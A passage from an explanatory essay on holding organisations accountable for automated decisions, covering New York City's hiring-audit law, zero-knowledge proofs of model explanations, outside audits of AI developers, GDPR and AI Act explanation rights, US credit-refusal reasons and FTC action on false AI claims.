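In the 2024 study *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the audit reports and notices of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices from 13 (3.3 per cent).

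The researchers could not conclude that the other employers had broken the law. An employer needs an audit only if it uses a covered tool, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered. Outsiders cannot tell an employer that has no covered tool from one that is hiding one. Wright and colleagues named the study after this problem.

Nearly all the audits that the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have treated groups that evenly, but an employer that receives a bad result can also avoid publishing it by dropping the tool or deciding that the law never covered it. The published audits are therefore a poor guide to hiring software in general.

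*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count that found only 19 published audits linked to the law in its first six months. It calls employers' discretion over coverage "unfettered".

### How employers can avoid the law or pass too easily

The discretion comes partly from the definition in the city's rules, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV can say that the score never outweighs the CV. Recruiters with 2,000 applications may read only the CVs with high scores, but an outsider would need internal records to show it.

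An employer can also rely on an audit that pools data from several employers, provided it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Pooling can hide discrimination. (These figures are invented.)

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 100 of 200 | 60 of 200 | 0.60 for women |
| Employer B | 60 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 0.60 for men |
| Both together | 160 of 400 | 160 of 400 | 1.00 |

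Both employers could publish the last row.

The audit does not have to cover age or disability, or test whether the tool picks people who are good at the job. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also raise concerns about which demographic groups the data include, how to interpret the impact ratios, and whether the data are reliable. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that has built software for complying with the law, so they know the published audits well but also have a commercial interest.

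The law doesn't require an explanation of any decision either. A rejected applicant who gets every notice the law requires will know that software assessed her, but not why she scored badly.

### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined how well the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, whereas the department had found one.

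These were possible violations, since the Comptroller faced the same uncertainty about coverage as the students. But the gap is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the audit, published in December 2025, called enforcement "ineffective" and cited inaccurate compliance reviews and problems handling complaints.

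The department received only two complaints about hiring tools in those two years. This is not surprising, because applicants can complain only if they know that an employer used a tool, so an employer that illegally sends no notice makes a complaint less likely. The city most needs an enforcer when employers don't disclose their use of AI or post audits, but the department had particular trouble identifying violations in those cases, according to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

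The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study and a published report on how such tools affect employees. Both could help, but employers could still decide for themselves that the law does not cover them. A simple repair would be to require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to screen applicants, and which software. An employer that published nothing would then be in breach, and one that lied would have left a false statement on record.

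### Proving an explanation without showing the model

Audits often stall because auditors can't get access to the system. A bank, for example, may refuse to show anyone its model. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, are a partial solution. They let one party convince another that a statement about secret information is true without revealing the information.

A common illustration uses a red ball and a green ball, otherwise identical, and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend hides the balls behind her back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell her whether she swapped them. If you were guessing, you would be right 20 times in a row only about once in a million attempts. Repeated correct answers therefore convince her that the balls differ, but she still doesn't know which one is red.

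Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, apply the idea to explanations. They use LIME, a method that explains one decision by fitting a simple model around it. LIME invents applicants similar to the real one, asks the bank's model about each of them, and looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ πᵢ × (f(zᵢ) − w·zᵢ)² + Σ |wⱼ|

Here zᵢ is an invented applicant, f(zᵢ) is the model's answer for that applicant, and w·zᵢ is the simple model's answer. πᵢ is larger for invented applicants who are closer to the real one. The last term pushes unimportant weights towards zero. The inputs with the largest weights become the explanation.

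For our bank, the procedure would go like this.

1. The bank publishes a commitment, a short string calculated from the model's weights. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the bank can't later find a different set of weights that fits it. The bank also fixes LIME's settings and commits to a secret random number.
2. The applicant sends her details and a random number of her own. The two numbers together determine which applicants LIME invents, so the bank can't pick ones that produce a convenient explanation.
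3. The bank's software makes the prediction, runs LIME and sends her both results with a proof.
4. Her software checks the proof against the published commitment. A valid proof shows that the invented applicants came from the two random numbers, that the committed model produced the answers about them, and that the explanation follows from those answers.

Proving something about a calculation takes far longer than doing it, so Yadav and colleagues avoid proving every step of the search for the best weights. The bank supplies its weights and a number that the sum cannot fall below, whatever the weights. If the sum for the bank's weights is almost as low as that number, the weights must be close to the best ones, however the bank found them.

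On a server with 64 processors, a proof for a small neural network took at most about 1.5 minutes to make and 0.12 seconds to check, and its size was 13 kilobytes. Making one proof at a time, the server could produce about 960 a day. An applicant far from the borderline may have only neighbours who get the same decision, which leaves LIME with nothing to explain. A variant called BorderLIME therefore first looks for the nearest invented applicant who would get the opposite decision. BorderLIME took 4.85 minutes per proof, compared with 1.17 for ordinary LIME with the same settings.

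The models were tiny. The networks had two layers of 16 units, or roughly 500 to 700 weights for these data sets, and the forests had five or six decision trees. Our bank's model has several hundred trees, and a large language model has billions of weights. The method shows that such proofs are practical for a very small lending model, but not that they can verify a chatbot's reasons.

### What the proof leaves out

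A valid proof establishes that the bank followed its stated method on the model it committed to. The proof is still valid if that model rejects applicants because of their postcodes. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions while producing harmless-looking explanations, and that preventing this would require a further proof about how the bank trained the model.

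The proof doesn't show that LIME was a good choice. Bordt and colleagues found that explanation methods often disagree, so a bank could pick whichever explanation suited it and still produce a valid proof. The proof also doesn't show that the applicant can understand a list of five weights.

Everyone also has to check proofs against the same published commitment, or the bank could give each applicant a different one. If a loan officer overrules the model, a proof about the model's prediction doesn't show why.

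Fairness can be proved separately. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) calculates a limit on how differently a model can treat two groups, using the model's secret weights and general facts about the groups, such as their average incomes, which can come from a census. This avoids the usual work of running the model on thousands of individual cases. Producing the proof for a network with 47 million weights took 343 seconds.

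A bank could in principle prove both things about one committed model. An auditor would still have to decide whether the census figures describe the bank's applicants and whether a gap in approval rates is the right measure. The proofs are most useful to people who will never get full access to the model, such as applicants.

### Outside auditors at the leading AI developers

The companies that build the most powerful models have few binding duties to give outsiders access, and most of the access they have agreed to give is voluntary. Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that the three companies agreed in May 2026 to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, evaluate models before launch. Those tests concern national security and public safety, not whether a model's explanations are true.

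In September, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who may do the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest.

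The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by 31 January 2027. There is no stated deadline for finishing the audits. The companies will also set the standards themselves, and these are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company could keep both promises by hiring a firm in December and giving it an easy standard in January.

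A standards body that the companies themselves are planning might fill the gaps. In July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed one modelled on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Kahn (2026) saw momentum building behind the idea. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that work had begun, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 without government oversight.

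Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had first wanted federal oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, writes that the body would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or who would have to join. They did not expect the first evaluations to include Meta or many developers of open models, and some people in the industry feared that the body would become a barrier to competitors.

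The planners listed Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as a possible scientific adviser, though they had not yet approached everyone on their list. He is well qualified, but if he took the post while still a director, he would be advising a body that certifies OpenAI's auditors. Desai's rule about disclosing relationships would then apply.

Some proposals would give outsiders much deeper access. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would make developers embed outside evaluators, and that Amodei wants evaluators to have "employee-like access". *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California has proposed independent monitors inside laboratories. Neither proposal is law. Evaluators with that much access could read internal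 records and question staff to check whether a company follows its own safety policy, as well as test how its models behave.

### Whether the companies should pay

AI developers have the money to pay auditors, while some of the standards body's planners doubt that the government's testing centre has enough resources for the work. Companies already pay the accountants who audit their books, and Desai argues that accountants and security assessors have spent decades developing rules to keep such work independent.

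The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by assessors they selected, and proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. The comparison with FINRA also supports the critics, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA and a federal agency supervises it, while the planned AI body would have no such supervisor.

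Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other measures, such as requiring them to fix the problems testers find. Otherwise, she said, evaluations could end up as "a checkbox exercise".

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Each factory chose and paid its own. Esther Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013 that these auditors often recorded emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half the factories in their experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the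 limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much the payment mattered on its own. It does suggest that industry money is less of a problem than letting each company choose its auditor. AI developers could pay into a similar pool and accept whichever qualified auditor they were assigned. Repeating the measurements would be harder to arrange than in Gujarat, where a second team could go back to the chimney, because a second team of AI auditors would need the company to grant access again and provide the same version of the model.

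## Enforcing a person's right to an explanation

An applicant refused credit usually can't hire an auditor, but the law may let her make the bank explain its decision. In the European Union she can use data protection law and, for some decisions, newer rules on AI and consumer credit. In the United States she can use a credit law from the 1970s.

### The ten-euro phone contract

In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her too great a credit risk.

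CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). This article entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them by automated means alone. The authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain, and the company went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. It had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also sent her a score showing very good credit standing, which made the refusal harder to understand.

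CK won in October 2019. The judgment became final, but Dun & Bradstreet told her nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, declined to act because it thought the company had done enough. CK sued again. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, what the company had to tell her. It answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after she had won.

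### What the company has to explain

The Court held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe concisely and intelligibly the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data to reach the result, so that she can understand which of her data it used. It must do this even if its system is complicated, so our bank couldn't refuse to explain its model on the grounds that it has several hundred decision trees.

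The expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted much more. He thought CK should receive her data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. To let her check the answer, he also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be enough on its own. The explanation is meant to let a person give her view of the decision and contest it, and few people could do that with a formula they can't read. A points table might suffice, since its formula is short enough to follow.

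The Court of Justice suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far a change in her data would have changed the result. Such an explanation could be as selective as Bob's letter to Alice. The words "actually applied" offer some protection, because a company that describes principles it didn't use, or hides one it did, has not given the explanation the Court requires. Dun & Bradstreet, for example, has to explain why the score it sent CK differed from the assessment that led to her being refused.

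Companies can still protect trade secrets, but they can't decide alone what to withhold. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a secret or other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when a secret was at risk, but the Court held that EU law doesn't allow this. Because the person has to rely on officials to assess information she hasn't seen, those officials need to be able to understand the company's model.

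### From request to remedy

An applicant refused by our bank could proceed like this.

1. She asks in writing for a copy of her data, whether the bank decided by automated means alone, and how it reached the result. The request is free. The bank has one month to reply, which it can extend by two more if the request is complicated.
2. She compares the reply with her own records. If the bank has the wrong figure for her debt, she can demand a correction at once.
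3. If the reply is late or empty, she complains to the data protection authority, goes to court, or does both. If the bank pleads a trade secret, she asks the authority or court to examine the information.
4. She asks for a specific order, such as an explanation by a certain date, with a penalty for each day of delay.
5. Once she has the explanation, she can contest the decision before someone with the power to change it, and claim compensation if the bank's breach of the law harmed her.

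None of this entitles her to the loan. The bank may explain itself perfectly and refuse her again.

She may also have to work out whom to ask. A lender could say the score came from a credit agency, while the agency could say the lender made the decision. The Court of Justice largely resolved this problem in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, carry out or end a contract with a person. The agency then owes her an explanation.

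### What changed after the ruling

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) lists several later cases on automated credit decisions. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, and in November a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks on people before visiting their homes.

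In 2026, SCHUFA also introduced a new score, running from 100 to 999 points and based on 12 criteria, which people can recalculate themselves. It is much like the points table that our bank could have chosen. We can't credit the ruling alone for this change, since SCHUFA had been under public pressure for years, but it shows that a large credit agency can sell a score that people can understand. A lender that feeds the score into its own complicated model would still have to explain that model.

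### The drivers who sued Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have tested the same rights in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. In an early victory in 2021, a court ordered Uber to reinstate five British drivers and one Dutch driver, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate drivers wrongly accused of fraudulent activity* (2021) reports. The court ruled by default because Uber hadn't put up a defence, so it tested few of the arguments.

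The Amsterdam Court of Appeal issued the main rulings on 4 April 2023, in three linked cases. In one, Uber had accused drivers of fraud and closed their accounts. The drivers lost a significant part of their income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case. In another, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares in advance and calculated their average ratings. In the third, WageIndicator also reports, Ola drivers asked about the company's "fraud probability score", its profile of their earnings and its allocation of rides.

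Uber argued that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions didn't apply to the closed accounts because its staff had reviewed them. The lower court accepted this, but the Court of Appeal treated the decisions as solely automated because it found on the facts that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court, a set of London barristers' chambers. Uber's reviewers are a good example of symbolic compliance, since the company had people in the role the law calls for but couldn't show that they affected the decisions.

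The court found that allocating rides, setting fares, rating drivers and scoring them for fraud could also be automated decisions with significant effects. It ordered the companies to explain the logic behind such decisions, including which factors had counted. The companies claimed trade secrecy, but the court held that this could not justify withholding information needed to explain the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. This was a stricter rule than the balancing test the Court of Justice set two years later, so a company in the same position today would have a somewhat better argument for secrecy.

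On 5 October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court held that Uber had not fully obeyed the order, because it had failed to explain why it closed two drivers' accounts, one in the UK and one in Portugal. The penalty was 4,000 euros a day with no upper limit, and it had reached 584,000 euros after 146 days, according to WageIndicator's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* (2023). The judge called the failure serious and questioned whether Uber was withholding information on purpose, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, an announcement by the union that supported the drivers. The court found Uber's explanation to a third driver sufficient, as Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* reports.

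Uber owed the drivers 584,000 euros by then, but it remains unclear how much it paid them. Because this penalty had no limit, Uber owed more the longer it delayed. The penalty in the 2021 case was 5,000 euros a day but was capped at 50,000, so delay beyond ten days would have cost Uber nothing more.

### The Dutch regulator's fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for closing drivers' accounts automatically and not informing them adequately. The case covered 2018 to 2022. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator, explains that Uber's systems suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings, without any human involvement.

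Uber disputes this and is appealing. It says that it never automated permanent removals, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021 (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The regulator acknowledges that Uber has since stopped the practice, according to PPC Land.

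The number of drivers affected is relevant to the size of the fine, but it matters less to a driver who suddenly has no income. An appeal court may well reduce the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that companies were challenging, or courts had annulled, close to 40 per cent of the 7.1 billion euros in announced GDPR fines.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation in Article 86. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) entitles her to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

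Article 86 binds the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, so our bank would have to explain its decision even if it had bought its model from another company. The right applies to lending because the Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. It also covers decisions in which a loan officer takes part, since the decision only has to be based on the system's output. But it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

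Lawyers can reasonably disagree about when Article 86 starts to apply. The pre-amendment text of the EU AI Act's *Article 86* gives the date as 2 August 2026, and the amending law, known as the Digital Omnibus, did not change that date. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) explains that the amending law postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, along with most duties attached to them, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending. An applicant refused a loan could argue that Article 86 was not postponed and that the Act already lists lending as a high-risk use. The bank could reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. Until a court decides, the applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 alone.

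The bank might avoid Article 86 for longer by keeping its old model. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains that systems already in use before the new date generally fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that a company can keep selling new copies of an unchanged system without extra duties. Public authorities, however, must make even their older systems comply by 2 August 2030.

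Applicants may also not know that a high-risk system was involved in a decision about them, and so have no reason to ask for an explanation. The Act's separate duty to tell them is among the provisions that were postponed. Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority under the Act, but several countries had not appointed one when the Future of Privacy Forum published its timeline. Article 86 is also missing from the Act's list of fines for specific breaches, so national law determines the penalty.

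For consumer loans, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive is less well known but may help more. Countries have had to apply it since 20 November 2026. It lets people ask for a clear explanation and a human review when a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data. The word "involves" helps applicants because a bank can't avoid these duties by having a loan officer sign the result. Applicants have to rely on their own country's version of the directive.

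### Specific reasons in the United States

American applicants have been entitled to reasons for a credit refusal since the 1970s, whether or not a computer made the decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give her the reasons or tell her that she can ask for them.

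The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under Regulation B, a lender does not meet this requirement by saying that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. Our bank's old letter, "you did not meet our lending criteria", would therefore have broken American law decades before explainable AI became a topic of discussion.

The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must be factors the lender actually considered. The lender can't omit a principal reason because an applicant would find it puzzling, but it needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her. The commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. A lender that uses a scoring system may choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just passed or the average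 for all applicants. As with Shapley values, the choice of comparison may change the reasons.

Regulation B comes with a sample form on which lenders can tick reasons such as "length of employment" or "excessive obligations in relation to income". The form protects a lender only if the ticked reasons are the true ones. In a 2023 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the rule, warned lenders against ticking the closest reason when it isn't the real one. If a model marks an applicant down for her profession, for example, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would not be an accurate reason. If it marks her down for where she shops, the lender should say what kind of shop or purchase counted against her. The bureau had made clear in a 2022 circular that a lender can't defend itself by saying its model is too complicated to understand.

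The Bureau has since become much less active, and in May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents. An applicant should therefore check that a circular is still in effect before she quotes it. But the duty to give specific reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it remains even if a circular is withdrawn. The Act also lets her sue for her losses, for up to 10,000 dollars in punitive damages, and for her legal costs, so she doesn't need the Bureau to act on her behalf.

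### Colorado and California

States have tried to extend such rights beyond credit. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that would have required organisations to give the principal reasons when a high-risk AI system contributed to a decision against someone, including decisions about jobs and housing. The legislature delayed the law, then replaced it in May 2026 before it had taken effect. Under the new law, which starts on 1 January 2027, an organisation will have 30 days after a decision against someone to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person will also be able to correct wrong data and ask for a human review, but only the state's attorney general will be able to enforce the law.

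California's rules on automated decision-making technology came into force in January 2026, but businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. People will be able to ask how the technology processed their data and how the business used the result. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision, a standard Uber's reviewers might not have met.

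Lending counts as a significant decision under the rules, but California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal law on financial privacy, including much of what a bank holds about loan applicants. The rules will therefore probably be more useful to someone refused a job or a flat than to someone refused a loan.

### One refusal, two letters

Suppose our bank operates under both EU and American law and refuses the applicant who earns 28,000 euros and owes 12,000. It could send her this letter:

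> Thank you for your application. We use advanced, explainable AI to treat every customer fairly. Unfortunately, your score did not meet our lending criteria. Our scoring method is confidential, so we cannot discuss individual results.

Or it could send her this one:

> We have refused your application for a loan of 10,000 euros. A computer model made this decision, and no member of staff reviewed it. The model used your income (28,000 euros), your debts (12,000 euros), your payment record (one missed payment, in May 2025) and your nine years in your job. It estimated a 58 per cent chance that you would repay the loan, and we lend at 65 per cent or more. Your debts counted most against you, followed by the missed payment and your income. Your time in your job counted in your favour. If you had owed 9,000 euros and nothing else had been different, we would have approved the loan. If a figure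 is wrong or you disagree with the decision, you can reply to this letter, and a loan officer who can reverse the decision will look at your application again. You can also complain to the data protection authority.

| Test | First letter | Second letter |
|---|---|---|
| EU: which of her data did the bank use? | Fails | Passes, with figures she can check |
| EU: how did it reach the result? | Fails, because "advanced AI" describes no procedure | Passes, with the estimate, the cut-off and what counted most |
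| EU: can she contest it? | Fails | Passes, if the loan officer really can reverse the decision |
| EU: has the bank handled trade secrets properly? | Fails, because it simply refused to explain | Passes, because it withheld nothing she needs |
| US: are the principal reasons specific? | Fails, because a missed score is not enough | Passes |
| US: are they the factors the model scored? | Fails, because it names none | Passes, if the list is true and complete |

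The American version would also need standard wording, such as a notice that discrimination in lending is illegal, and further details if the bank had used a credit report. In the EU, the bank must give the full explanation when the applicant asks for it, but sending it with the refusal would save her a month.

A form with ticks beside "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "delinquent credit obligations" would probably satisfy the American rule, Regulation B, if both were true. It would probably fail the EU test, because the applicant couldn't tell which figures the bank had used or how. Regulation B is stricter about omissions. A lender that sent only the sentence about owing 9,000 euros might satisfy a European court, but it would break Regulation B if her postcode had been another principal reason.

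The second letter passes only if it is true. If the model also used her postcode, the letter is ethics washing, and more convincing than the first. She can't discover this by reading it, so an authority would have to test the model.

### Why few people get this far

Many people don't know they can ask. PPC Land reports a Dutch survey in which nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human involvement when an automated system decides about them. CK was unusually persistent in litigating for years over a 10-euro phone contract. Others who know their rights may sensibly decide that even a loan isn't worth that much effort.

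The process is also slow. The French drivers' complaint that led to the 2026 fine dates from 2020, and an applicant who needs a car to get to work can't wait six years. Regulators rarely impose fines. Dutch authorities did so in 0.03 per cent of cases between 2018 and 2023, according to figures that PPC Land cites.

Each claimant also learns mainly about her own case. In October 2023 the Amsterdam court had to judge Uber's explanations driver by driver, with different results. An applicant refused by a bank may receive a flawless explanation and still not know whether the bank treats women or people from her district worse than other applicants.

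The GDPR right is weakest where a person took part in the decision. A bank could have a loan officer spend thirty seconds on each file and claim that its decisions are no longer solely automated. Applicants could cite the Amsterdam ruling in response, but they would need evidence of what the officer does, which the bank holds. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch regulator proposed a useful test: reviewers must have real authority to overrule the system and must use it when warranted. A regulator could ask the bank how often its officers overrule the system.

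Even the present right may change, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which these cases rely on. According to PPC Land, the proposal would turn an individual right into a set of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions.

### Whether individual rights are the wrong tool

In 2017 the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that a right to an explanation is probably not the remedy people are looking for. Most people lack the time and expertise to use it, and they usually want a better decision or no such system at all. The right may also make a system look accountable when hardly anyone can hold it to account. Edwards and Veale preferred measures that work on whole systems, such as assessing their impact before use, certifying them and letting outside bodies examine them.

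The evidence supports much of this. One inspection of our bank's model would reveal more about discrimination than a thousand accurate letters. It would also protect people who never complain and spare applicants from doing a regulator's work.

Other scholars, such as Margot Kaminski, see individual rights and the oversight of whole systems as complementary, and the Uber cases support this view. Sterling reports that the Swiss group PersonalData.io helped French drivers request data about the decisions affecting them, and that these requests eventually led to the Dutch regulator's investigation of the whole system.

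Drivers have since used their requests in court as well. WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises a collective action in which a Dutch foundation accuses Uber of unlawfully automating pay and the allocation of rides. The foundation's economists combined trip data that drivers had obtained through access requests, which allowed them to make estimates that no single driver could have made from his own file. They estimate that 48 per cent of the Dutch drivers in their data came to earn less per hour, losing 7,508 euros a year on average, and that 66.7 per cent of the British drivers lost an average of 5,337 pounds. Uber can dispute these preliminary estimates, since the foundation commissioned them for its own lawsuit and drivers who request their data may have done worse than those who don't.

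Refused loan applicants could do the same through a consumer group. If 400 of them requested their data and explanations, the group could look for pairs of applicants with the same finances but different decisions, and report what it found to the regulator. The critics are right that one applicant with a letter of explanation has little power over a bank. But without the right to that letter, the group would have to wait for the bank or the regulator to release any information.

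## Holding companies to what they publicly claim

A regulator can act against a bank without waiting for refused applicants to pool their letters. It can compare the bank's advertising with its conduct, and a false claim may be illegal even if no law required the bank to promise anything. Legislators can go further and require companies to publish a policy and follow it. A customer with enough bargaining power can also write a promise into a contract and withhold payment if the company breaks it.

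### What makes a false claim illegal

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, acts against companies that deceive their customers. Under its 1983 policy, it has to show three things to prove deception.

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead people.
2. It would mislead customers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
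3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers buy or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, so this law fits the behavioural definition of ethics washing well. The company must also have a reasonable basis for any factual claim when it makes the claim. The FTC can therefore win by showing that the company never did the tests its claim would require, even if nobody knows whether the claim is true.

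Suppose our bank advertises that it tells every refused applicant the main reason, but a fifth of its letters give the wrong one. The claim is false, a sensible applicant would believe it, and she might decide not to complain because of it. (The FTC has no authority over banks, but their own regulators apply similar rules.)

A vague claim such as "We value transparency" would be much harder to challenge than a specific one. Shareholders of Hewlett-Packard sued after its chief executive broke the ethics code the company had promoted, but a federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because such codes express aspirations. Since September 2026, the European Union has banned vague environmental claims, such as calling a product "environmentally friendly", unless the company can demonstrate excellent environmental performance, but it has no such rule for "responsible AI".

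### IntelliVision's claim of zero bias

IntelliVision, an American company that sells face recognition software, said its software was among the most accurate on the market and performed with "zero gender or racial bias", a claim specific enough to test. In December 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either statement. IntelliVision had submitted its algorithms to a government laboratory, which found that their error rates varied with people's sex and region of birth.

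IntelliVision also said it had trained the software on millions of faces. According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, it had used images of about 100,000 people and made altered copies of them. The FTC further alleged that the company couldn't support its claim that a photo or video would never fool the system.

Bias has several definitions, so a company might reply that its software is unbiased by one of them. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and later its chairman, said in a separate statement that unequal error rates don't always amount to bias. But IntelliVision hadn't told customers which definition it was using, so he held that it needed evidence for every reasonable reading of its claim. The same reasoning would apply to a bank that advertises "accurate explanations" without saying what accuracy means.

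IntelliVision settled with the FTC under an order that restricts what it can claim about its technology for 20 years, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker, but the company paid nothing. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. If IntelliVision breaks the order, it faces a penalty of about $53,000 for each violation.

### One severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies sells software that uses a language model to summarise hospital patients' records. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, where a hallucination is a false statement that the model makes up. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that at least four large Texas hospitals used its products.

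If the claimed rate means one severe error per 100,000 summaries, someone would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95 per cent confident that the claim is true. At ten minutes each, that would take 50,000 hours. Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check, but few hospitals could have repeated it.

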